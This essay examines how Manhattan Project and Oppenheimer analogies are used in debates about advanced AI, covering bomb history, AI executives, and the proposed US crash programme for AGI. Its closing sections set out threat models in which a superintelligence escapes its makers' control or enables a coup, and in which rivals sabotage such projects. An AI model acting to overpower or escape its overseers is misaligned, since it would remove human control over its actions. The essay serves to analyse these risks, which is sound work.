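# Los Alamos and Manhattan Project analogies in debates about advanced AI

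## What happened at Los Alamos and what an analogy with it can do

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946, with British and Canadian help. Its scientists designed the bombs at a laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. People who build, fund, regulate or oppose advanced artificial intelligence often compare their situation with the project, for different purposes. Some liken the heads of AI companies to Oppenheimer. Others want the United States to run a similar crash programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Staff at the Los Alamos laboratory, which now works on AI, also draw the comparison.

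### From fission to the Soviet bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom and releases energy. If each split frees enough neutrons to split more than one further atom, the reaction multiplies. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933 and kept quiet about it because of its military uses. After Hahn's result, the idea was hard to keep secret. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) counts three physicists who thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week, and a team in Paris published the decisive neutron measurements in April 1939. By the end of that month German officials had held a secret meeting on fission, and a project in the war office began immediately afterwards.

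In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to alert him to the possibility of a bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee in response, but the American effort spent only $15 million in total over the next three years. The committee's head, Lyman Briggs, filed away a British report that explained how a uranium bomb could work. The Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied, and took the results directly to American scientists. The United States seriously committed to the programme in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge. Over the next three years the programme spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three.

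Groves's project pursued two kinds of bomb at once. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety a bomb needs, and it behaves chemically just like the rest, so huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated it by physical means. At Hanford, Washington, reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, a new element that chemists could extract. Los Alamos, founded in 1943, designed the weapons that would use these materials. The uranium weapon was fairly simple. An explosive charge fired one piece of uranium down a barrel into another. Plutonium from a reactor would have started its chain reaction too early for that method and fizzled, so the designers surrounded a ball of it with shaped charges that crushed it inwards, a technique they called implosion.

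The Los Alamos scientists tested the implosion design in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, under the code name Trinity. American aircraft dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. According to Ord, about 140,000 people had died in Hiroshima within five months, and the death toll in Nagasaki was about 60% of Hiroshima's. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, almost four years sooner than American experts had expected, according to a University of Maryland dissertation by Houghton.

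In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for the US Congress, Stine (2009) puts the project's cost at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Ord counts spending only up to August 1945 and gets $1.83 billion. Both find that spending peaked at about 0.4% of US GDP, and Ord adds that the whole programme cost as much as nine days of the war. About 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge, 20% to Hanford and 4% to Los Alamos. Two thirds of all spending went on building facilities, and when employment peaked in June 1944, most of the roughly 125,000 workers were building or running them. Anyone who cites the Manhattan Project to show what money can do is therefore citing mainly the construction and running of factories. Scientific work was only 8% of the cost, but that share understates the scientists' importance.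 Ord doubts that any country could have found many more elite scientists before the war ended, whatever it paid.

### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb drove the early work. In 1940 two émigré physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, argued in a secret memorandum that no shelter would protect people against such a weapon and that the best response was to threaten retaliation with a similar one. For most of the war, the Manhattan Project's scientists and administrators firmly believed they were racing Germany, according to the US Department of Energy's history *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*.

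The belief had some basis. German physicists had recognised plutonium's potential by July 1940, and in April 1942 their reactor experiment produced more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans achieved the same result. But *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, relates that by the end of 1942 the Germans had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They never built anything like Oak Ridge. They had also mismeasured the properties of graphite, which American reactors used to slow neutrons, so they depended on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Half of the German nuclear physicists whose work was cited before 1933 had emigrated. The German programme never achieved a self-sustaining reaction.

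The Allies learned this late. The Alsos Mission, an American intelligence unit, followed the advancing troops through Europe and sometimes went ahead of them. When Strasbourg fell in November 1944, the mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found what he later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind even in reactor research. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, a US Army history, quotes his recollection that this discovery came eight months before the first bomb test. The mission got final confirmation when it captured the German sites and scientists at the end of the war. The Manhattan Project continued, though some of its scientists later protested. Its purpose had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to using the bomb on Japan.

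Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Ord judges the decision to race less harshly. He thinks the German threat was serious given what people knew at the time, and even with hindsight, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But he also gives an example of how ignorance of a rival's work can make a race more dangerous. In 1943 American scientists, who knew very little about the German work and feared that Germany might poison Allied food supplies with radioactive material, began theoretical work on radioactive poisons of their own. Better information could also have intensified the race. Ord thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their bomb programme had they known in 1942 how far the Americans had got.

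### The ignition calculation

In the summer of 1942 a group under Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller was studying whether a fission bomb could set off fusion, the merging of light atomic nuclei, in a quantity of heavy hydrogen. Teller noticed that the bomb's heat might also start fusion in the surrounding air or water. If the reaction heated the air next to it enough to keep going, it could spread around the Earth. Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind.

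A nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere only if the reaction it started in the air made energy faster than it lost it, as with an ordinary fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei was the only reaction with any real chance of spreading. But electrons in air heated by the explosion give off radiation, and because air is transparent, that energy escapes instead of warming the surroundings. The physicists calculated that the reaction would not spread, even on assumptions that made nitrogen far easier to ignite than anyone expected. The early calculations persuaded Teller, who had raised the possibility.

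Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after Trinity. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that he is not certain the wartime reasoning was exactly the same. The abstract, which appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, states that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". But the ending leaves open a "distant possibility" that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way, and calls further work "highly desirable". In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California, ruled the catastrophe out altogether. Igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

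The physicists were right, but it is harder to say whether their confidence before Trinity was justified. Ord points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because scientists at Los Alamos had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing. They had spent longer on that calculation than the wartime physicists had on theirs, and they knew more about fusion. With the whole world at stake, Ord would want the chance of a major error below 1%, and he doubts the wartime work met that standard. Secrecy had also ruled out external review, though he suggests a separate team could have analysed the problem independently.

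### Spies and the failure of international control

Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos despite the secrecy that kept reviewers out. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts four on its wartime staff: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass, and the army technician Oscar Seborer, whose role became public only in 2019. Fuchs had helped develop the implosion bomb, and the laboratory judges that his information was almost certainly the most useful. Soviet intelligence had other sources well before Los Alamos opened. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, gave it a summary of the report that Briggs had filed away, at about the time American scientists first learned of the report.

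One Soviet estimate put the material obtained by spies at 10,000 typewritten pages. Ord cites the common view that it saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The historian John Earl Haynes, in an interview in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies*, stresses that the Soviets learned which approaches had failed and did not have to try them. He has no doubt that they would have built a bomb without spies, but later and at greater expense. The Soviets also learned some things that no guard could have kept secret. Soviet scientists inferred that an American bomb project existed when the names of prominent physicists stopped appearing in journals, and Hiroshima showed everyone that a bomb was feasible.

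Ord applies this to AI, arguing that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals within about two months to two years. A leading developer therefore could not count on a long head start to make a powerful system safe, and would have to do safety research alongside its other work. He concedes that only the Soviet Union spied so well, and that it had sympathetic recruits available. He also calls his expectation that spying will keep working a guess.

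Secrecy also did harm after the war, when governments briefly discussed putting nuclear technology under international control. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) lists explanations for its failure: Cold War tension, reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy, domestic politics, and Soviet suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about powerful technologies, warn that radical schemes for control can win broad support that proves "tenuous and cynical" (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

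### How an argument from history works

Someone arguing from historical analogy identifies features that an earlier case shares with the present one and concludes that what followed from them then will, or ought to, follow now. A long list of similarities proves little by itself. The shared features must be the ones that produced the earlier result, and nothing in the present case can prevent that result from happening again.

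Stine tested an argument of this kind, made by American policymakers who had cited the Manhattan Project as a model for energy research. The study compared the two on funding, sense of threat, clarity of goal and the eventual customer. Federal energy research had received $118 billion over 35 years, in 2008 dollars, which was more than five times the cost of the bomb but spread far more thinly. The threat of a German bomb led to one concrete task, while energy research had to serve several aims that sometimes conflicted. The government wanted the bomb for its own use, whereas a new energy technology has to sell. Stine concluded that the analogy might help in thinking about funding but was of limited use for energy policy.

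Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, followed up their reference lists, and kept 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. The works fall into four problem areas. Some, including Ord's, study the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it. Others deal with international security, for example by adapting nuclear deterrence theory to rival AI programmes. Many look for models for international institutions and agreements, above all in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The newest group deals with domestic safety regulation and borrows from the rules for nuclear power stations. The nuclear analogy,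 as scholars use it, therefore covers more than the wartime years.

Hatz defends the analogy against the usual objection, which is that AI and nuclear technology differ too much. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, private companies lead its development, inspectors would struggle to monitor it, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful, because scholars mostly don't use it to find a policy to copy. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and strategic stability, which help them say exactly where AI differs. They also draw warnings from the history, such as the fate of the Baruch Plan, which counts against any AI agreement that would lock in one country's lead. Some of the history encourages them to make bolder proposals, since serious people once discussed putting atomic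 energy under an international authority. Scholars can also learn from the differences, for example by working out why nuclear-style inspections would fail for software.

This is a good defence of a particular kind of scholarship, but it has limits. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, so authors who rejected the comparison were less likely to enter the sample. The analogy can also encourage bold thinking in favour of very different policies. Hatz's examples tend to support international control, but the same history can make a national crash programme seem conceivable. Ord, who finds the bomb's history among the most informative cases, still advises readers to treat it "not as a map", and notes that the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote. Hatz grants that copying a nuclear policy directly requires the two technologies to be much more alike, and that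 stricter requirement applies to a call to build AGI the way Groves built the bomb.

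## The comparison between Oppenheimer and the heads of AI companies

### Who makes the comparison

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made the comparison himself. He told the New York Times that the American effort to build the bomb was "a project on the scale" of OpenAI, a remark that Jennet Conant, writing in Alta, treats as a boast. In the same newspaper he paraphrased Oppenheimer: "Technology happens because it is possible." The essay *Beauty and the Bomb*, from House of Beautiful Business, gives the line as Oppenheimer's own. But *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) quotes a narrower sentence from Oppenheimer, in which he says that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them". Altman's version extends a remark about discovery to engineering, where people have more choice. Otto Hahn could discover fission at a laboratory bench, but the bomb existed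 only because a government decided to pay for Oak Ridge and Hanford.

When Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* came out in July 2023, Altman posted that he had hoped it would inspire children to become physicists, but that it "really missed the mark on that". He thought *The Social Network*, about the founding of Facebook, had managed this for startup founders, according to LatestLY. Two months later, New York Magazine published a profile titled *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023). In his own remarks, Altman treats the bomb project mainly as a model of ambition.

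When people asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. He told the New York Times in May 2023, after leaving Google to speak freely about AI's dangers, that he no longer said this. Oppenheimer made the remark at his 1954 security hearing, adding that scientists argue about what to do with a thing only after they have made it work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, points to a similar attraction. He sees superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every kind of mental work, as the ultimate tool for scientific discovery.

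Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) has strongly influenced the comparison at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some employees were already comparing themselves to Oppenheimer in 2023. The Information reported in 2026 that the staff book club had ordered 100 copies of the book and that Rhodes had travelled to San Francisco to speak to the club. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the book among his favourites and has said he identifies with Szilard, who later campaigned to keep the chain reaction under human control.

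Rhodes does not share his readers' alarm. He told The Information that every new technology sets off a moral panic, and recalled preachers who called coal the "devil's excrement". In his view, society slowly develops legal and moral controls for each invention. Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" for civilisation at 25%. The pattern Rhodes describes is reassuring only if people have time to correct their early mistakes, as they did with coal and cars, and Amodei doubts that they will.

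### The case for building it first

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of powerful AI that opens with a film scene in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence. In a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he writes that humanity is entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". The main argument people make with the Oppenheimer comparison starts from inevitability. If somebody will build the dangerous technology anyway, and the first builder's choices affect how much harm it does, then people who take the danger seriously should build it first.

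Tallarita, a legal scholar, read Rhodes's book to learn why physicists kept building something they thought could wipe out humanity. He found reasons that sound "eerily similar" to what AI developers now say. One was that nobody can stop science. Rhodes writes that the scientific method does not filter for benevolence, so knowledge comes with its dangers. Another was that the enemy would build the bomb. Frisch and Peierls wanted one to deter Germany, even though they thought it might kill too many civilians for Britain to want to use it. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, concluded in 1941 that a bomb was inevitable because some country would act on ideas that everyone would soon have, and he started taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later.

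Tallarita's list also includes national prestige and disbelief. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy inside atoms could destroy the Earth, but he did not expect it to happen. Tallarita admits to something similar. He read a book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered his friends about the subject ever since, but he has not meaningfully changed his life. He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, people will very probably build it, for some of the same reasons.

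The claim that the technology is coming regardless is plausible as a forecast, but it is not enough to justify taking part. If the outcome is fixed, joining the effort changes nothing, and Tallarita himself observes that inevitability makes the question of whether to build pointless. Anyone who wants to justify building AI carefully must therefore make the weaker claim that the technology is coming but who builds it, and how, still makes a difference. They must also show that their own work does not bring the danger closer.

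The bomb's history is discouraging on that last point. The scientists trying to stay ahead of Germany inadvertently sped up the Soviet bomb, because there were spies among them. Still, Chadwick's longer-term prediction was right, since a second country soon had the bomb.

AI companies face a commercial version of the same problem. Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic, which gained a reputation for caution but also added another competitor. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, publicly resigned from Anthropic. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI with human intentions, publicly agreed about the danger. In a post quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill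 Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

Days later Amodei called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the development of the most advanced AI, with more outside observers. That proposal implies that a careful company cannot set a safe pace alone, even if it leads the field. Critics such as Current Affairs, in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, reject the bargain and ask why private companies should have such power over the human future at all.

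### Scientists who objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler. In March 1944 he heard General Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its bomb effort, and in December he left. Security officials made him promise not to tell his colleagues why. An AI scientist writing in Scientific American points out that no other scientist left, even after the Nazi threat had ended, and wants AI researchers to avoid repeating that history.

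Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which his former colleagues tested seven months later. His influence came afterwards, through the Pugwash Conferences, which he helped found and which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss arms control. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Other scientists stayed on the project and argued over how the bomb should be used. In June 1945 a seven-member committee at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, chaired by the physicist James Franck, sent the War Department what became known as the Franck Report. The committee reasoned that the United States could not keep its nuclear monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or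 on a barren island, before observers from other nations. Within a week a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

In July Szilard, who had sat on Franck's committee, collected about 70 signatures in Chicago on a petition to President Harry Truman. It asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had still refused to surrender. Oppenheimer would not let the petition circulate at Los Alamos. Groves delayed it, and it almost certainly never reached Truman.

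Szilard is an uncomfortable model for the head of an AI company because he helped persuade the government to develop the bomb and then had no say in how it used the weapon. An essay in Portside calls the 1939 letter to Roosevelt the nuclear age's first great act of scientific responsibility. That description is fair, but the letter also started the programme that Szilard later tried to restrain.

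*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece published in Common Dreams on 4 December 2026, applies this history to AI developers. It draws the lesson that scientists have considerable influence and, with it, a profound moral and political responsibility. The historical record supports the claim about influence better for the years before and after the project than for the war itself. Scientists got the programme started, and after the war they founded what is now the Federation of American Scientists and campaigned successfully for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States. During the war, secrecy suppressed their dissent, as an earlier Common Dreams essay stresses.

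AI staff have more freedom to object than Rotblat had. Coxon could post his reasons publicly, and senior people at Anthropic answered within days. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reported that other researchers also thought safety work was falling behind. But Rotblat's case suggests that one principled resignation does little to slow a large project. A mass departure, which nobody at Los Alamos tried, might have done more because elite scientists were so hard to replace.

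### Who decides and who pays

In October 1945 Oppenheimer told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. In Nolan's film, in a scene that Torenberg (2026) retells in *AI’s Oppenheimer Moment*, Truman replies that people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki do not care who built the bomb: "They care who dropped it." The real meeting was about as hostile, and the line reflects how the project divided responsibility. The University of California ran Los Alamos under a government contract, Oppenheimer reported to Groves, and the president had the final word. Oppenheimer advised on the bomb's use but had no power to withhold it.

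The head of an AI company both builds the technology and decides when to release it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, therefore compares Altman and Amodei with the American president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. This comparison likens them to Truman more than to Oppenheimer. She notes that a launch could kill multitudes within half an hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when someone uses it to attack infrastructure or develop a biological weapon, for example. But one person still makes a decision that could eventually affect millions.

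Altman defends release as a public service. He says in the Atlantic's 2023 profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* that OpenAI could have spent five more years building in private, but that the public would have had no chance to prepare for the shock. Oppenheimer had no such option because the army required secrecy. The argument for openness is reasonable, but it lets the company that sells the technology decide when the public learns about it.

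Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in early 2026 over who controls a model's use. Anthropic restricted what the American military could do with its models, and in February it refused the Pentagon's final offer, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. On 4 March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never given an American company. Amodei later apologised for his handling of the crisis but said he would fight the label in court, according to *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026).

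Torenberg, who works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took the Pentagon's side with a thought experiment in which a private company owned the bomb in 1945 and its chief executive, Oppenheimer, offered Truman only conditional access, with a switch that disarmed the weapon near cities. Torenberg grants that the right response is not obvious, but he thinks anyone who objects to government control must explain why somebody else deserves the power. The challenge is fair, but its force depends on treating AI as a weapon, and Anthropic also sells its models to businesses for ordinary work. The newsletter Forever Wars, in *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To*, attacked Amodei from the other side and asked what Anthropic had expected when it signed a contract with the Pentagon.

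The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), a Financial Times column translated into Arabic by Al Bayan, argues that the real difference between the two cases is their political economy. The Manhattan Project was the ideal type of state industrial policy, whereas AI came out of the commercial logic of search engines and advertising, and its main actors are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest. As a result, people don't fully trust their warnings. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke of existential risk and asked for regulation, critics at once suspected them of seeking rules that would protect their own market position, a suspicion the Franck Report could not have raised.

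Private finance also makes AI development harder to stop. In his newsletter *Against historic normalization* (2026), Tooze repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project with more than $400 billion of investment in AI data centres. Tooze contrasts "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" with today's "trillionaire greed". This is too simple as a description of individuals, since Fortune reported in August 2026 that Altman had built a fortune of $3.3 billion without holding OpenAI shares. But a chief executive who owns no stock must still satisfy investors, and Albergotti's *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (2026) describes Anthropic raising tens of billions of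 dollars from people who want a profit.

The comparison is still useful because, as Gibbons notes, it draws attention to the danger of giving any one person enormous responsibility. Financial pressure makes it hard for a chief executive to delay a model, but someone still has to approve the release. Oppenheimer bore some responsibility even though he could only advise, because he could have supported a demonstration and did not. The heads of AI companies have more control over their models than he had over the bomb, so the case for holding them personally responsible is stronger.

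Gibbons also notes that some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. AI companies have boards that can in principle overrule or dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back within five days.

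## The proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI and the case against a race

### What the Commission asked for

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on how trade with China affects American security. At the top of its *2024 Report to Congress*, submitted on 19 November 2024, it asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also direct the defence secretary to give a "DX rating" to items that AI development needs. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others.

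All 12 commissioners voted for the report and agreed to count the AGI recommendation among its ten most important. Because they approved 32 recommendations at once, the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them felt about AGI.

Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in early 2025 that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. He said the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and cited as precedents the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which he described as "all contracts with industry".

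That is true but incomplete. General Groves decided what his contractors would build, and the government was the only customer. The Commission borrowed mostly the Manhattan Project's approach to purchasing. It named no director or budget, and Kuiken said it had left the method to the executive branch.

Government purchasing would also add less than it did in 1942, when nobody else would have paid for Oak Ridge. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that four American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. He said Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years (Chan 2026). A shortage of money is therefore a poor argument for a federal programme, though such a programme could still impose tighter security or get equipment delivered sooner.

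Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to get well ahead, spend part of its lead on making the technology safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

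His argument shows that being first justifies a crash programme only if the lead is decisive. The Commission was less clear about what kind of system it meant. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every kind of thinking, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that merely matches people might give its owner a useful lead, but only something close to superintelligence could plausibly give a decisive one.

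### What became of the recommendation

In 2025 the Commission applied the language of being first to another technology, quantum computing. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes a national goal called "Quantum First", which would have the United States achieve useful quantum computing by 2030. In it, the Commission "presumes" that China is racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and is probably hiding its best work. The Commission also classified one recommendation, on competition with China in advanced technology.

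The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) appeared on 18 November, with chapters on Chinese data policy and China's AI supply chain. A Chinese-language summary by Radio Free Asia (2026) describes several of its 30 recommendations but mentions no AGI programme. The Commission wants independent security assessments before Americans use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. Exporters of advanced chips would have to certify that sales to China did not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. In August, Kuiken, by now vice chair, had called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

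Commission proposals can take years to become law, if they ever do. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, an interview about the 2025 recommendations, Kuiken credited the Commission with the idea for a biotechnology bill that Congress had still not passed. On AI, Congress has concentrated on hardware. In April 2026, Whitford reported in *US House committee urges stricter controls to win AI chip race* that several pending bills would limit China's access to chipmaking tools or to American chips and computing power. An executive order created the Genesis Mission, the federal programme for AI in science.

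### Whether China was racing

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected as soon as the 2024 report came out that the Commission had given no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The report has almost 800 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentions AGI only where the Commission recommends that the United States build it. China's 2017 plan for AI aims for world leadership by 2030, but its targets are for the size of an industry. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles although the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

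Kuiken answered in the Axios interview that Americans should expect China to surprise them at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it had pulled ahead. Scientists on the Manhattan Project reasoned similarly about Germany, whose bomb programme had stalled. Such precaution is sensible up to a point, but no finding about China could count against it, since a lack of evidence may just mean that the surprise is still to come.

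Most of the evidence that has emerged since then supports Lovely. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in manufacturing, health care, government and the armed forces rather than pursue AGI, and that they care most about cheap models, wide adoption and robots. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about reaching AGI. Chan judged that China's best models were several months or more behind the American ones.

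In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Chinese AI companies publish detailed technical reports and give away their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A secret state project could still exist, but the companies' conduct does not suggest one.

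Members of Congress who worry about China now tend to describe a different contest. In a joint report from November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that China gives away open-weight models to make other countries dependent on it, and that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Chan thinks such copying is serious but cannot fully explain the quality of Chinese work. To the extent that the committee is right, an American crash programme would have trouble keeping its lead, because any model it released would help its rivals catch up.

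### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman start from the premises of the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that if these premises hold, a race would endanger the country that started it.

One danger is that the project could provoke a war with China. China has nuclear weapons, so a superintelligence could give the United States a decisive advantage only if it could stop China from retaliating. Chinese leaders would therefore have reason to see the project as a threat to their country's existence and to act before it was finished. They might attack data centres with cyberweapons or conventional missiles and gamble that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

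Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack the project. China might fail to see what was at stake, but then the United States would have no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety. Espionage does not help either, because China would keep up if its spies could steal the model weights and would have more reason to attack if they could not.

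The early nuclear age is a partial counterexample, because the United States had a monopoly on the bomb for four years and did not attack the Soviet programme. But American experts expected that programme to take longer than it did, and a first Soviet bomb would not have left the United States defenceless. A government that believed its rival was months from a permanent lead would be under much greater pressure to attack.

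A second danger is that the winner loses control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it is both worse and more likely if AI can give one country a decisive advantage. A system able to overpower the world's armed forces could also overpower its makers. And one country could get that far ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast, perhaps because AI was doing the research. Safety methods that worked on weaker models might then fail, with little time to find new ones.

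If the United States avoided both disasters, the company, project director or part of the security services that controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over China. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. A race would also leave little time to design safeguards, and secrecy would keep the public out of the discussion.

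When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI, he agreed that there were "definitely risks along the way". But he said he would rather the American government had the capability, and would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". Many people who fear a race would share that preference. It settles who should have a superintelligence if somebody can control it, but it doesn't address the possibility that nobody can. It also assumes that American democracy would survive having one.

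Aschenbrenner's reply is better, because a country that is well ahead could slow down and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that his plan would reach that point. The plan requires China to let the United States finish, and then either accept American terms or lose a confrontation without inflicting unbearable harm on Americans. It also requires a government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration.

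Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker against someone who wants AGI for ordinary economic and military strength. They acknowledge that if AI improves gradually, other countries can keep pace, and that a country may gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from building it first. In that case, a race would be less dangerous, winning it would be less valuable, and Chinese policymakers, who care most about putting AI to use, would have chosen the better strategy.

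### Sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country dominance. They expect this threat to deter such projects, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also warn, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

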